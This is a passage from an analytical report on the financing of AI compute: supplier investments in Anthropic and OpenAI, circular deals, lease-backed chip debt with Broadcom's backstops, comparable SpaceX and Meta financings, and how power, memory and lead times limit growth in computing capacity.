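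The deals also affected the investors' own research. Executives at one cloud company agreed that paying for both a partner's models and their own amounted to spending twice, so part of that investment may have replaced work the company would otherwise have done itself. Such replacement makes the net gain to AI research smaller than the sum invested. Another document describes a partnership as a bridge until the cloud company's own model could compete. In that case, the investment gave the cloud company, a second competitor, some knowledge of frontier methods, which makes the net gain larger.

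### Chipmakers as investors

Chipmakers have made the same kind of deal, often investing in stages. The news site Observer reports that Anthropic is set to spend more than $20 billion on AMD's chips and servers, and that AMD may buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the equipment reaches agreed milestones. This protects AMD, which pays only if Anthropic installs its hardware, but Anthropic has to find the money for the first machines elsewhere.

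Nvidia and AMD announced deals with OpenAI on this principle in autumn 2025. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in steps, as OpenAI installed up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price rose. OpenAI could then sell those shares to help pay for the chips. Reaching the maximum in either deal depended on years of construction, and the letter of intent did not bind Nvidia to invest the full sum.

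Some deals involve three companies. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft uses Nvidia chips in many of its data centers, so the money Nvidia invests in Anthropic could return to Nvidia through Microsoft's chip orders.

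Amazon's commitment has grown the most. It had invested or pledged $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in April 2026 it promised up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion due immediately, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Dividing the investment by the spending commitment gives the largest share of the bill that the investor's money could cover.

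| Investor in Anthropic | Investment | Anthropic's spending commitment | Largest share that the investment could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | $4 billion | $4 billion | 100% |
| Google, 2023 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | 85% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, 2025 | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion | 50% |
| Amazon, all pledges to April 2026 | Up to $33 billion | $110 billion | 30% |
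| AMD, 2026 | Up to $5 billion | More than $20 billion | 25% |

In 2023, Amazon's investment in Anthropic could have covered Anthropic's whole bill to Amazon. Under the later deals, Anthropic must get most of the money for its computing bills from customers or from investors that do not sell it computing power.

Announced investments are often paid late, paid only in part, or announced again as part of another deal. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that its May 2026 funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. That is probably the same $5 billion Amazon promised in April, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice. In autumn 2026, Observer reported that AMD's $5 billion still depended on deployment milestones.

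The money from Anthropic's November 2026 share sale is easier to trace. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that, alongside the public offering, the company sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Anthropic's founders sold some of the shares in the public offering and received about $2 billion of the proceeds, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company therefore raised about $105 billion before fees, roughly a quarter of it from the private sale to suppliers and others.

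### What OpenAI spent on compute

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending and found that final training runs took about a tenth of research and development compute. The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, making the full cost $2 billion, and added this to training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research compute from training compute.

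Inference then took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute budget and final training runs about 7%. The remaining two thirds went to experiments and other research. The two-year assumption makes little difference. Final runs fall to 8% of research and development compute if OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, and rise to 12% if the $1 billion was the whole cost.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Its figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Denain and Wu add that money is an imperfect measure of computing work. Experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development spending at Z.ai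 and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide error bars on both figures.

By 2025 OpenAI was paying Microsoft far more than it was receiving from it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. These payments were probably larger than Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI since 2019. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

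### Anthropic's compute, revenue and losses

Shortly before its share sale, Anthropic added results for the third quarter of 2026 to its prospectus.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 | About $8 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 | $0.69 billion |
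| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion | $0.59 | $0.57 billion |

In 2025 Anthropic spent more on compute alone than it earned in revenue, and investors covered the difference. A year later revenue covered nearly all of its running costs, including research, so most of the new capital could go towards capacity that Anthropic had not yet started to use. The company had about $70 billion of committed spending due within twelve months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

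Headlines about the prospectus often gave a much larger loss, $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of this, $94.3 billion came from revaluing financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The shares Anthropic owed became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. This part of the loss used no cash and took no chips away from research. Investors who held the notes gained a similar amount on paper.

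Anthropic's third quarter was less profitable than its second because the company ran short of compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, it took on $5 billion of capacity under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones and were a main cause of the quarter's loss. The $5 billion was about half of the quarter's compute bill. A company that books early pays less for each chip but may be left with chips it cannot use. Observer reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of its contractual obligations, or must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity.

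### Customers and researchers share the same machines

Revenue pays for research, but chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, grew faster than the company could add compute. The Indian Express reports that the company limited free use and raised some prices.

If demand had doubled in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic had served all of it without adding machines, it would have had to move another $2.38 billion of compute from research and internal use to serving customers. That would have cut the roughly $5.93 billion of compute for research and internal use by 40%. If research compute normally grows fivefold a year, a developer with 40% less of it permanently would run almost four months behind. In practice, Anthropic could refuse some customers or raise its prices, as it did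 in 2025, and research would lose less compute.

Over a longer period, revenue from the same customers helps research. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in that half-year, nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Some of this went on staff and sales, but much of the rest could pay for more machines. Once they arrive, research can end up with more compute than it lost. The wait depends on what is available to rent, and is about two years for a new gigawatt-scale site.

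A surge in demand can therefore slow a developer's research for some months and speed it up later. The early loss may matter more for a milestone one year away, but the revenue almost certainly matters more for one five years away, provided the developer can still buy chips with it.

### Circular financing and real capacity

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics argue that this makes the companies appear to be growing when money is only passing back and forth between them. Investors raised this concern about AI companies before Anthropic's share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

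Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips. The cash returns to the chipmaker, so the two companies have in effect swapped shares for chips. The developer can use the chips to train a model. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

The swap adds to the world's compute only if the chipmaker would not otherwise have made the chips. Nvidia's gross margin is up to 75%, so chips that sell for $10 billion may cost it only $2.5 billion to make. If its factories had spare capacity, the deal would lead to extra chips at a low cost to Nvidia. If other buyers were waiting, Nvidia would give up $10 billion of ordinary sales, and the chips would only move from one company to another. Mostly, other buyers have been waiting. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported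 in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. So in the short run, circular deals have probably affected which companies get chips more than the total number made.

There is good evidence that the hardware exists and is in use. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. Anthropic also paid extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which it would hardly have done if its existing machines had been idle.

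Outside customers also pay for much of this use. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded what its suppliers and the other buyers paid for shares in the November placement. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue, and none more than 10%. This is strong evidence against the claim that the demand is only suppliers' money coming back to them. It is weaker evidence of lasting demand, because some customers may be start-ups spending investors' money. Others buy a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from distillation.

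Critics have a stronger case when they say that these deals can give a misleading picture of demand. A supplier's sales to a company it has funded show less about demand than sales to a stranger. Deals worth "up to" $100 billion are announced years before the machines are installed, and some may never be installed. Customers who fear a shortage reserve more chips than they need, as the cloud company that complained of hoarding found. Chipmakers and power companies plan their expansion based on such orders. If they build too much, compute will be more plentiful for a few years, but its growth may then fall sharply. Near-term AI milestones would then arrive earlier and more distant ones later.

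A fall in confidence would also affect suppliers, developers and cloud companies at the same time. Suppliers with falling share prices would have less to invest in developers, who would then buy fewer chips, and the suppliers' sales would fall again. The cloud company that planned to rent out a defaulting partner's machines could do so if one developer failed, but it would struggle to find customers if demand fell everywhere. The existing chips would still work, so a developer with cash could rent them cheaply, and its research might speed up for a while before the drop in new chip orders began to slow it down.

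## Borrowing against long-term leases of AI chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme. Other companies had borrowed the money against the rent Anthropic would owe under leases it had signed.

### How rent becomes chips

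The developer first signs a lease, usually for five years, on chips it does not yet have. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for that one transaction, then borrows the price of the chips from banks, insurers and funds that lend to companies. The SPV buys the chips and rents them to the developer. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the developer stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

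Suppose an SPV borrows $1 billion at 5.75% a year to buy AI chips and repays it in five equal yearly payments. Each payment is about $236 million. If the developer's lease payments cover these, it pays about $1.18 billion in all, including about $180 million in interest. The developer can use all the chips from the start, whereas $236 million in cash would have bought less than a quarter of them in the first year.

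Lenders need rent that the developer cannot easily stop paying. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, point out that from 2027 Anthropic can end one of its leases with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Few lenders would finance five years' worth of chips based on that contract. However, Anthropic has to pay most of its commitments whatever happens, which would also make a pause in development more expensive.

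A separate company (the SPV) holds the lease, the chips and the debt, so lenders know exactly which payments and equipment they have a claim on. They still have to judge whether the developer can keep paying for five years, and Anthropic's large revenues are barely a year old. A backstop, which is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' loss if the developer stops paying, reduces that worry. Chip suppliers have a reason to offer one because they profit from every chip the SPV buys.

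### Anthropic's first chip lease

Anthropic's first deal of this kind paid for tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. Anthropic ordered the chips well before the loan. Google agreed in October 2025 to give Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs, and by December Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*.

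Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that on June 8, 2026, an investor partner took over agreements to buy racks and lease them to a customer. Apollo (2026), the asset manager that led the lending, announced the deal a day later and named Anthropic as the customer. The lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years from a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform.

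The debt has three tranches, or slices, each with its own interest rate and its own place in the order of repayment.

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes, and investors specialising in asset-backed debt bought the A2 notes, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*.

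Epoch AI expects the lenders to release the $34.5 billion to the SPV in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. At each stage there is roughly enough new equipment to serve as collateral for the money lent. If deliveries run late, the lending is delayed too, so the SPV does not pay interest on money it has not yet spent.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The lenders receive the proceeds of a sale, and Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to $29 billion. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. The B investors can be repaid only from Anthropic's payments and any sale proceeds left after the A1 and A2 investors have taken their share.

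### What the backstop saves

Investors asked for 8.5% without Broadcom's support and 5.75% with it. The gap is 2.75 percentage points, and on the $24 billion A2 tranche it comes to $660 million a year:

$24 billion × (8.5% − 5.75%) = $660 million

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop to A2 investors, because they are also repaid before B investors. Part of the gap reflects this priority, which they would have even without the backstop.

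The bound should be a little higher, because B investors paid only 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of notes, according to The Paypers. If the SPV repays those notes in one sum after five years, the discount raises their true yield to between 8.8% and 9%, and the bound to between $720 million and $780 million. The yearly saving shrinks as Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

That saving could bring a new capability a little over two weeks sooner. In the example of the $1 billion loan, the yearly payment is $236 million at 5.75% and would be $254 million at 8.5%. For the same rent, a developer that borrows at the lower rate can therefore lease about 7.6% more equipment. The two-week estimate assumes that the developer finances all its compute this way every year and that its compute otherwise grows fivefold a year.

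That is a small effect, and Broadcom's backstop probably mattered more for raising the full amount than for lowering the interest rate. The investors who bought the $4.5 billion of notes without a backstop were the ones most willing to bet on Anthropic. Nobody knows what rate, if any, would have attracted another $30 billion without a backstop in June 2026.

### The buildings

The racks need buildings with power and cooling, which Anthropic's programme financed separately. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Fluidstack, which supplies computing capacity to AI developers, rents the buildings from the project companies and leases the space to Anthropic.

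| Site | Developer | Power for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
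| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 billion |

The sizes and debts come from Epoch AI, and the last column divides debt by size. This ratio is not the price per gigawatt, because a developer that puts in more of its own money needs to borrow less.

Lenders who finance a building provide money before there is anything to rent, a risk that lenders to a chip SPV mostly avoid. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as each one is ready. Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease begins. If Fluidstack then stops paying, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment towards the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Even with this support, the $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points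 more than the A2 notes. Epoch AI attributes the difference to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

The leases also differ in length. Fluidstack has rented Lake Mariner for ten years, with two five-year extension options, while Anthropic has leased the racks for five years. When the lease on the first racks ends, someone will have to fill the building with new ones, or Fluidstack will owe rent on an empty building.

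Working at five sites saved time that money alone could not have. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 had all mined bitcoin, so they already controlled large power connections, which can take years to obtain. Several developers could also build at once, whereas a single company would have had to find and prepare one site after another.

### The $63 billion deal and its guarantee

On October 26, 2026, Blackstone, another large asset manager, and three banks announced $63 billion in financing for more Broadcom chips and networking equipment, with deliveries starting in 2027. A new SPV will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic for five years. About $43.5 billion of the financing, or 69%, is senior debt, which the SPV repays first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Observer puts the junior debt at roughly $18 billion, with a yield above 10%,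 and Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of it.

If Anthropic defaults and the SPV sells the racks for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease, Broadcom guarantees the difference. For example, if Anthropic owes $100 and the racks sell for $60, Broadcom pays $72.50 − $60 = $12.50.

The table shows who would lose money in such a sale. It assumes the SPV owes its lenders the same $100, of which $69 is senior debt and $31 junior.

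| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders get | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Nothing | $69 | $31 |
| $80 | Nothing | $69 | $11 |
| $60 | $12.50 | $69 | At most $3.50 |
| $30 | $42.50 | $69 | At most $3.50 |

Junior lenders take the first losses, Broadcom takes the rest, and senior lenders depend on Broadcom's ability to pay.

The losses then depend on the price of used chips. In the earlier example of a loan at 5.75%, the SPV still owes about 63% of the original price after two years. Broadcom would avoid paying only if racks of that age sold for at least about 46% of their original price, and the junior lenders would recover everything only if the racks sold for about 63%. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, argues that lenders underestimate the chance of finding a second customer, and compares the chips to Spirit Airlines' aircraft, which found a new operator after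 Spirit stopped flying. But an airliner can fly for decades, while Epoch AI's cost estimates for data centers allow for computing equipment that lasts as little as three years. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

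Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI has collapsed, when other developers would not be short of chips. Resale prices would already be low, and a forced sale of several gigawatts of racks would push them down further.

Lenders carried more of this risk in October than in June. The share of the debt without Broadcom's support rose from 13% to about 29%, and the interest rate on that portion rose from 8.5% to more than 10%. Investors may have become more comfortable lending against Anthropic's rent, or Broadcom may have become less willing to guarantee it. Broadcom's potential liability still grew. It estimates that it could owe up to $43 billion on the October deal once all the racks are in place, in addition to $29 billion on the June deal. The total of $72 billion exceeds Broadcom's own debt of roughly $65 billion in May 2026. The two liabilities will probably not peak at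 the same time, because Anthropic will be paying off the June lease while the October racks arrive.

In The Information, Campbell and Pau called the June deal a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its chips. Nvidia supports its customers in similar ways but has far more money. The rating agency Moody's counts Broadcom among the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would raise the risk. In August, SiliconANGLE relayed a report that Broadcom was seeking $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and perhaps $30 billion of junior debt, so more deals may follow.

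The October deal covered only chips that Anthropic had already agreed to rent. Anthropic's leases connected with Broadcom total about $161.2 billion before interest, and Observer reports that the deal transferred part of that obligation without changing the rent. The SPV pays for the equipment at purchase, and the lenders wait up to five years for Anthropic's rent. Without the lenders, a supplier would have to wait for the money and would have less cash in the meantime to produce the next order.

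### Loans that suppliers can turn into shares

Anthropic's suppliers have also agreed to lend to it directly. The company has the option to borrow $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google by issuing convertible notes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). It has not yet borrowed most of this money. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $6.2 billion of current debt, in notes held by Amazon.

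Broadcom's part is the largest, at $42 billion. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic can use the money to pay rent, and that it could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion five-year lease of TPU capacity. Spread evenly, the lease costs about $6.3 billion a quarter, so $42 billion would cover around 20 months of rent. With a loan like this, a developer whose customers arrive a year later than planned could keep its chips and continue its research during that year.

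The financing becomes more expensive if the developer's business weakens. The notes normally carry 9% interest. UA.News reports that if Anthropic misses revenue targets in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and the lender may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. A $100 note would then become shares worth about $118, at the other shareholders' expense. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

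The notes protect Anthropic much better against a slow year than against a collapse, because in a crisis it might not get the money at all. Business Standard reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's rent due immediately and also limit its use of the notes. Anthropic has also had to place cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

Broadcom has a reason to lend even then. If Anthropic misses a payment to an SPV that Broadcom has guaranteed, Broadcom may owe billions of dollars at once. Broadcom can avoid that bill by lending Anthropic the rent, but it then holds Anthropic's debt. The SPV's lenders would find a run of rent payments reassuring, but they would learn little from it about Anthropic's customers if the money came from Broadcom.

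Anthropic warns in its prospectus of conflicts of interest, since Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware affect how much compute Anthropic can get. Anthropic said that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources. An investment-grade credit rating, which pension funds and insurers usually require, would also help. With one, Anthropic would pay only 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on its existing $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. As of late October, the three main agencies had not published a rating for the company.

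### SpaceX and Meta

In November 2026, SpaceX borrowed against its own future lease payments, in a larger deal than Anthropic's in June. Apollo and Goldman Sachs sold about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which should arrive in the first half of 2027, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. Investors wanted more notes than were on offer, so the sale grew. UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) describes how a vehicle called Saturn Funding Trust issues most of the debt and passes the money to another company, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX.

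Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX took over in February 2026, tried this method in October 2025. Its $20 billion financing package included up to $12.5 billion of debt, borrowed through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years, according to TechRepublic's *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025). Nvidia invested almost $2 billion in the equity portion of the package.

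SpaceX's interest rates help show how much Broadcom's backstop is worth. TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* gives a yield of 7.66% on senior notes due in April 2031, almost two percentage points more than Anthropic's A2 notes, even though SpaceX has investment-grade ratings, which Anthropic lacked. IBTimes UK's *Investors Handed SpaceX $44 Billion for AI Chips* (2026) describes the lease and mentions no guarantee from Nvidia. If there is none, Anthropic's lower rate was probably due mostly to Broadcom's backstop, although lending conditions also changed between June and November.

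A second comparison supports the same conclusion. SpaceX's senior notes due in April 2033 yield 8.259%, and its junior notes due the same month yield 8.36%, so investors wanted only a tenth of a point more to be repaid after the senior noteholders. If repayment order made as little difference in Anthropic's deal, nearly all of the 2.75 points was due to the backstop, and the true saving was close to $660 million a year. Repayment order probably mattered more in Anthropic's deal, because it is important only if the tenant defaults, and investors had less reason to trust an unrated company.

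SpaceX starts paying rent as each delivery arrives, but the chips earn nothing until they are running. At rates of about 8%, interest on $44 billion is roughly $300 million a month. The day after the sale, Musk warned that AI companies would need hundreds of billions of dollars to cover delays between delivery and operation, but he did not show how he had reached that figure. A developer that leases chips before it has the power and cooling to run them pays rent without speeding up its work.

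Meta financed its Hyperion data center in Louisiana differently, through a joint venture that owns the site. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. Meta announced in October 2025 that the site would cost about $27 billion to develop, and TechRepublic mentions a $29 billion financing package for Meta's data centers. Meta rents the buildings for four years at first, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to pay the owners for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit.

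So Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. Its advertising business earns enough to reassure investors, so no supplier had to back the deal. Without the joint venture, Meta would probably have lost almost no time in opening Hyperion, because it could have paid for the site from its own cash flow or with ordinary bonds. The joint venture did leave Meta with more cash and a way out after four years.

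A strong tenant can make a weaker company's debt attractive to lenders. In late 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was arranging a $4.3 billion loan secured on chips linked to a contract with Meta. According to UA.News, lenders offered far more than CoreWeave asked for, even though its ordinary bonds yielded more than 16% at the time.

### How much sooner the chips arrived

The debt that Epoch AI traced is more than five times what Anthropic's annual revenue was when it announced its plan. Anthropic could not have ordered chips on that scale if it had paid for them out of income. But it had other alternatives to borrowing, and its income soon grew. By May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and investments that it could easily sell, nearly four times the cost of the racks in the June deal.

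Anthropic could therefore have bought those racks outright by the summer of 2026, though it had many other bills to pay. But it had to reserve chips and get construction started earlier, from November 2025 to the spring. Lenders supplied money for the buildings in that period, and Epoch AI notes that much of the financing came together before Anthropic's revenue took off. The first $21 billion of chip orders came six months before the loan. Anthropic could not have paid for those orders out of revenue, but Broadcom accepted them, perhaps because it expected investors to take over the leases, as they did in June.

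Lease-backed debt saved Anthropic at most about two and a half months, by a rough estimate. Suppose that without the debt Anthropic had waited from November until May, and about a gigawatt of TPUs had arrived six months later as a result. People who knew Anthropic's plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, so the missing gigawatt would have been up to 29% of its compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that permanently has 29% less is about two and a half months behind. Anthropic's research would have been delayed by less than that, because it would have lacked the gigawatt for only six months. It could also have shortened the wait by selling more shares in the winter, at a lower price.

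The gain for AI as a whole is smaller still, and may be zero. If Anthropic had not taken the TPUs, Google could have used them for its own models or rented them to another developer. Broadcom's manufacturers could also have used the production capacity to make other AI chips. The nearly $50 billion of debt is evidence that Anthropic got compute earlier than its income allowed, but not that the world made more chips in 2026, when buyers already wanted more than factories could deliver.

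The buildings are easier to count as an addition, because the loans paid for new construction. But sites with large power connections were scarce, so TeraWulf or Hut 8 could probably have found another tenant with a strong guarantor.

Long leases may do more to increase the supply of chips later in the decade. If a supplier has years of contracted demand and lenders ready to pay on delivery, it can reserve factory capacity that it would not risk reserving on a developer's promise alone. Broadcom expects its revenue from AI chips to double from about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year to $230 billion in 2028. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want AI XPV Platform to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028.

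At the price of the June deal, racks for 20 gigawatts would cost almost $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in June, about 84%, it would be promising about $580 billion before any rent came in. No company of its size could credibly promise that much, so most of the debt would have to be backed by smaller guarantees or the developers' own credit. Epoch AI thinks later deals could become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform as expected. The unsupported part of the October deal was four times as large as in June, and it was more expensive.

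## When money limits growth and when something else does

Suppose a developer can pay for 100,000 chips, its suppliers can deliver 80,000, and its data centers have power for 60,000. It will run 60,000, and another billion dollars or another shipment of chips would not raise that number until the data centers get more power. Economists call the power supply in this example the binding constraint. Financing brings advanced AI forward only when money is the binding constraint or can be used to loosen the one that is.

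A developer with enough money can outbid a rival for a site that already has power, but this doesn't add to the world's supply of power. The developer can also pay a manufacturer in advance to expand a factory, which does add to the world's supply of what the factory makes, though usually only after years. So in the short run, money can limit one company while chips or electricity limit the industry.

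Prices are some guide to what is limiting growth. If chips and sites are scarce, rents and chipmakers' margins rise, and developers have cash they cannot spend. If money is scarce, lenders charge more and chips go unsold. In late 2026 there were signs of both. Microsoft cut its spending plan because suppliers were late, and Anthropic paid extra for computers at short notice. Around the same time, investors wanted a yield of more than 16% to hold bonds from the chip-rental company CoreWeave.

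### Chips, memory, power and buildings

Nvidia can keep its high margins because buyers are waiting for its chips. Supply responds slowly, since a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Governments can also cut off supply. In November 2026 lenders had billions of dollars available for Chinese firms but put the loans on hold because new American restrictions threatened the firms' access to chips, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

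An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and by December 2025 Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply. The processor is useless without this memory, so a memory shortage limits the supply of AI chips just as a processor shortage does. Some of the companies whose output is scarcest are now also financing their customers. Micron and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, were among the buyers in Anthropic's private share placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

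Developers can afford electricity but have trouble getting it. Observer cites a projection by the research group Energy Innovation that American wholesale electricity prices will be 25% higher by 2030 because of recent legislation. If a gigawatt site paid the whole increase, its yearly cost of $8.5 billion would rise by about $150 million, or less than 2%. Developers could afford a much larger increase. Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, told Observer that the binding constraint is now "electricity and permitted capacity".

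Permits became less certain in November 2026, when candidates sceptical of data centers did well in the American midterm elections. Goldman Sachs estimates that local bans on new construction could affect 45% of the capacity planned in the United States, much of it in Texas, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Developers will presumably move some of those projects elsewhere, but a project that moves needs a new site and a new power connection, which delays it even if its lenders are willing to wait.

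Financing can produce compute quickly where power and buildings already exist. Volta, a cloud company founded in 2026, borrowed $5 billion in mid-October for a data center in Tydal, Norway, where a bitcoin miner already ran computers on hydropower. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026) reports that Volta will hand over 133 megawatts in two phases, finishing in March 2027. That is about five months after the loan, while a new gigawatt site takes two years, so money was probably the binding constraint in Tydal.

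### Lead times that grow with scale

Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in the scale of a computing project adds about a year to the time between deciding to build it and running it. A developer can rent a small cluster within weeks, but a larger one requires fitting out a building, and a much larger one requires a new site, new power plants and eventually new chip factories.

When larger projects take longer to build, growth slows even if nobody is short of money. Suppose a developer's orders grow fivefold a year, so that every 17 months it orders a project ten times as large as the last. If the first project takes one year to build and the next takes two, the second opens 29 months after the first, and the compute delivered grows only about 2.6-fold a year. To keep deliveries growing fivefold a year, the developer would have to increase its orders about 200-fold a year, which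 no investor would fund.

The calculation applies to a single project that keeps growing. A developer can avoid part of the delay by spreading its orders over many smaller sites, as Anthropic did with its five data centers, and by taking over machines from other users. Both methods eventually run out, because the number of bitcoin mines with large power connections is limited and a developer cannot hold more than 100% of the world's chips.

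Longer lead times also make finance harder to find. An investor in the Volta project needs to estimate AI demand in spring 2027, while investors in a power plant or chip factory that opens in 2030 have to guess what demand will be then, and many will wait for more evidence. A project may therefore lack money because it takes so long to build, which can make it hard to tell a physical limit from a financial one.

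### What lenders charge, and for what

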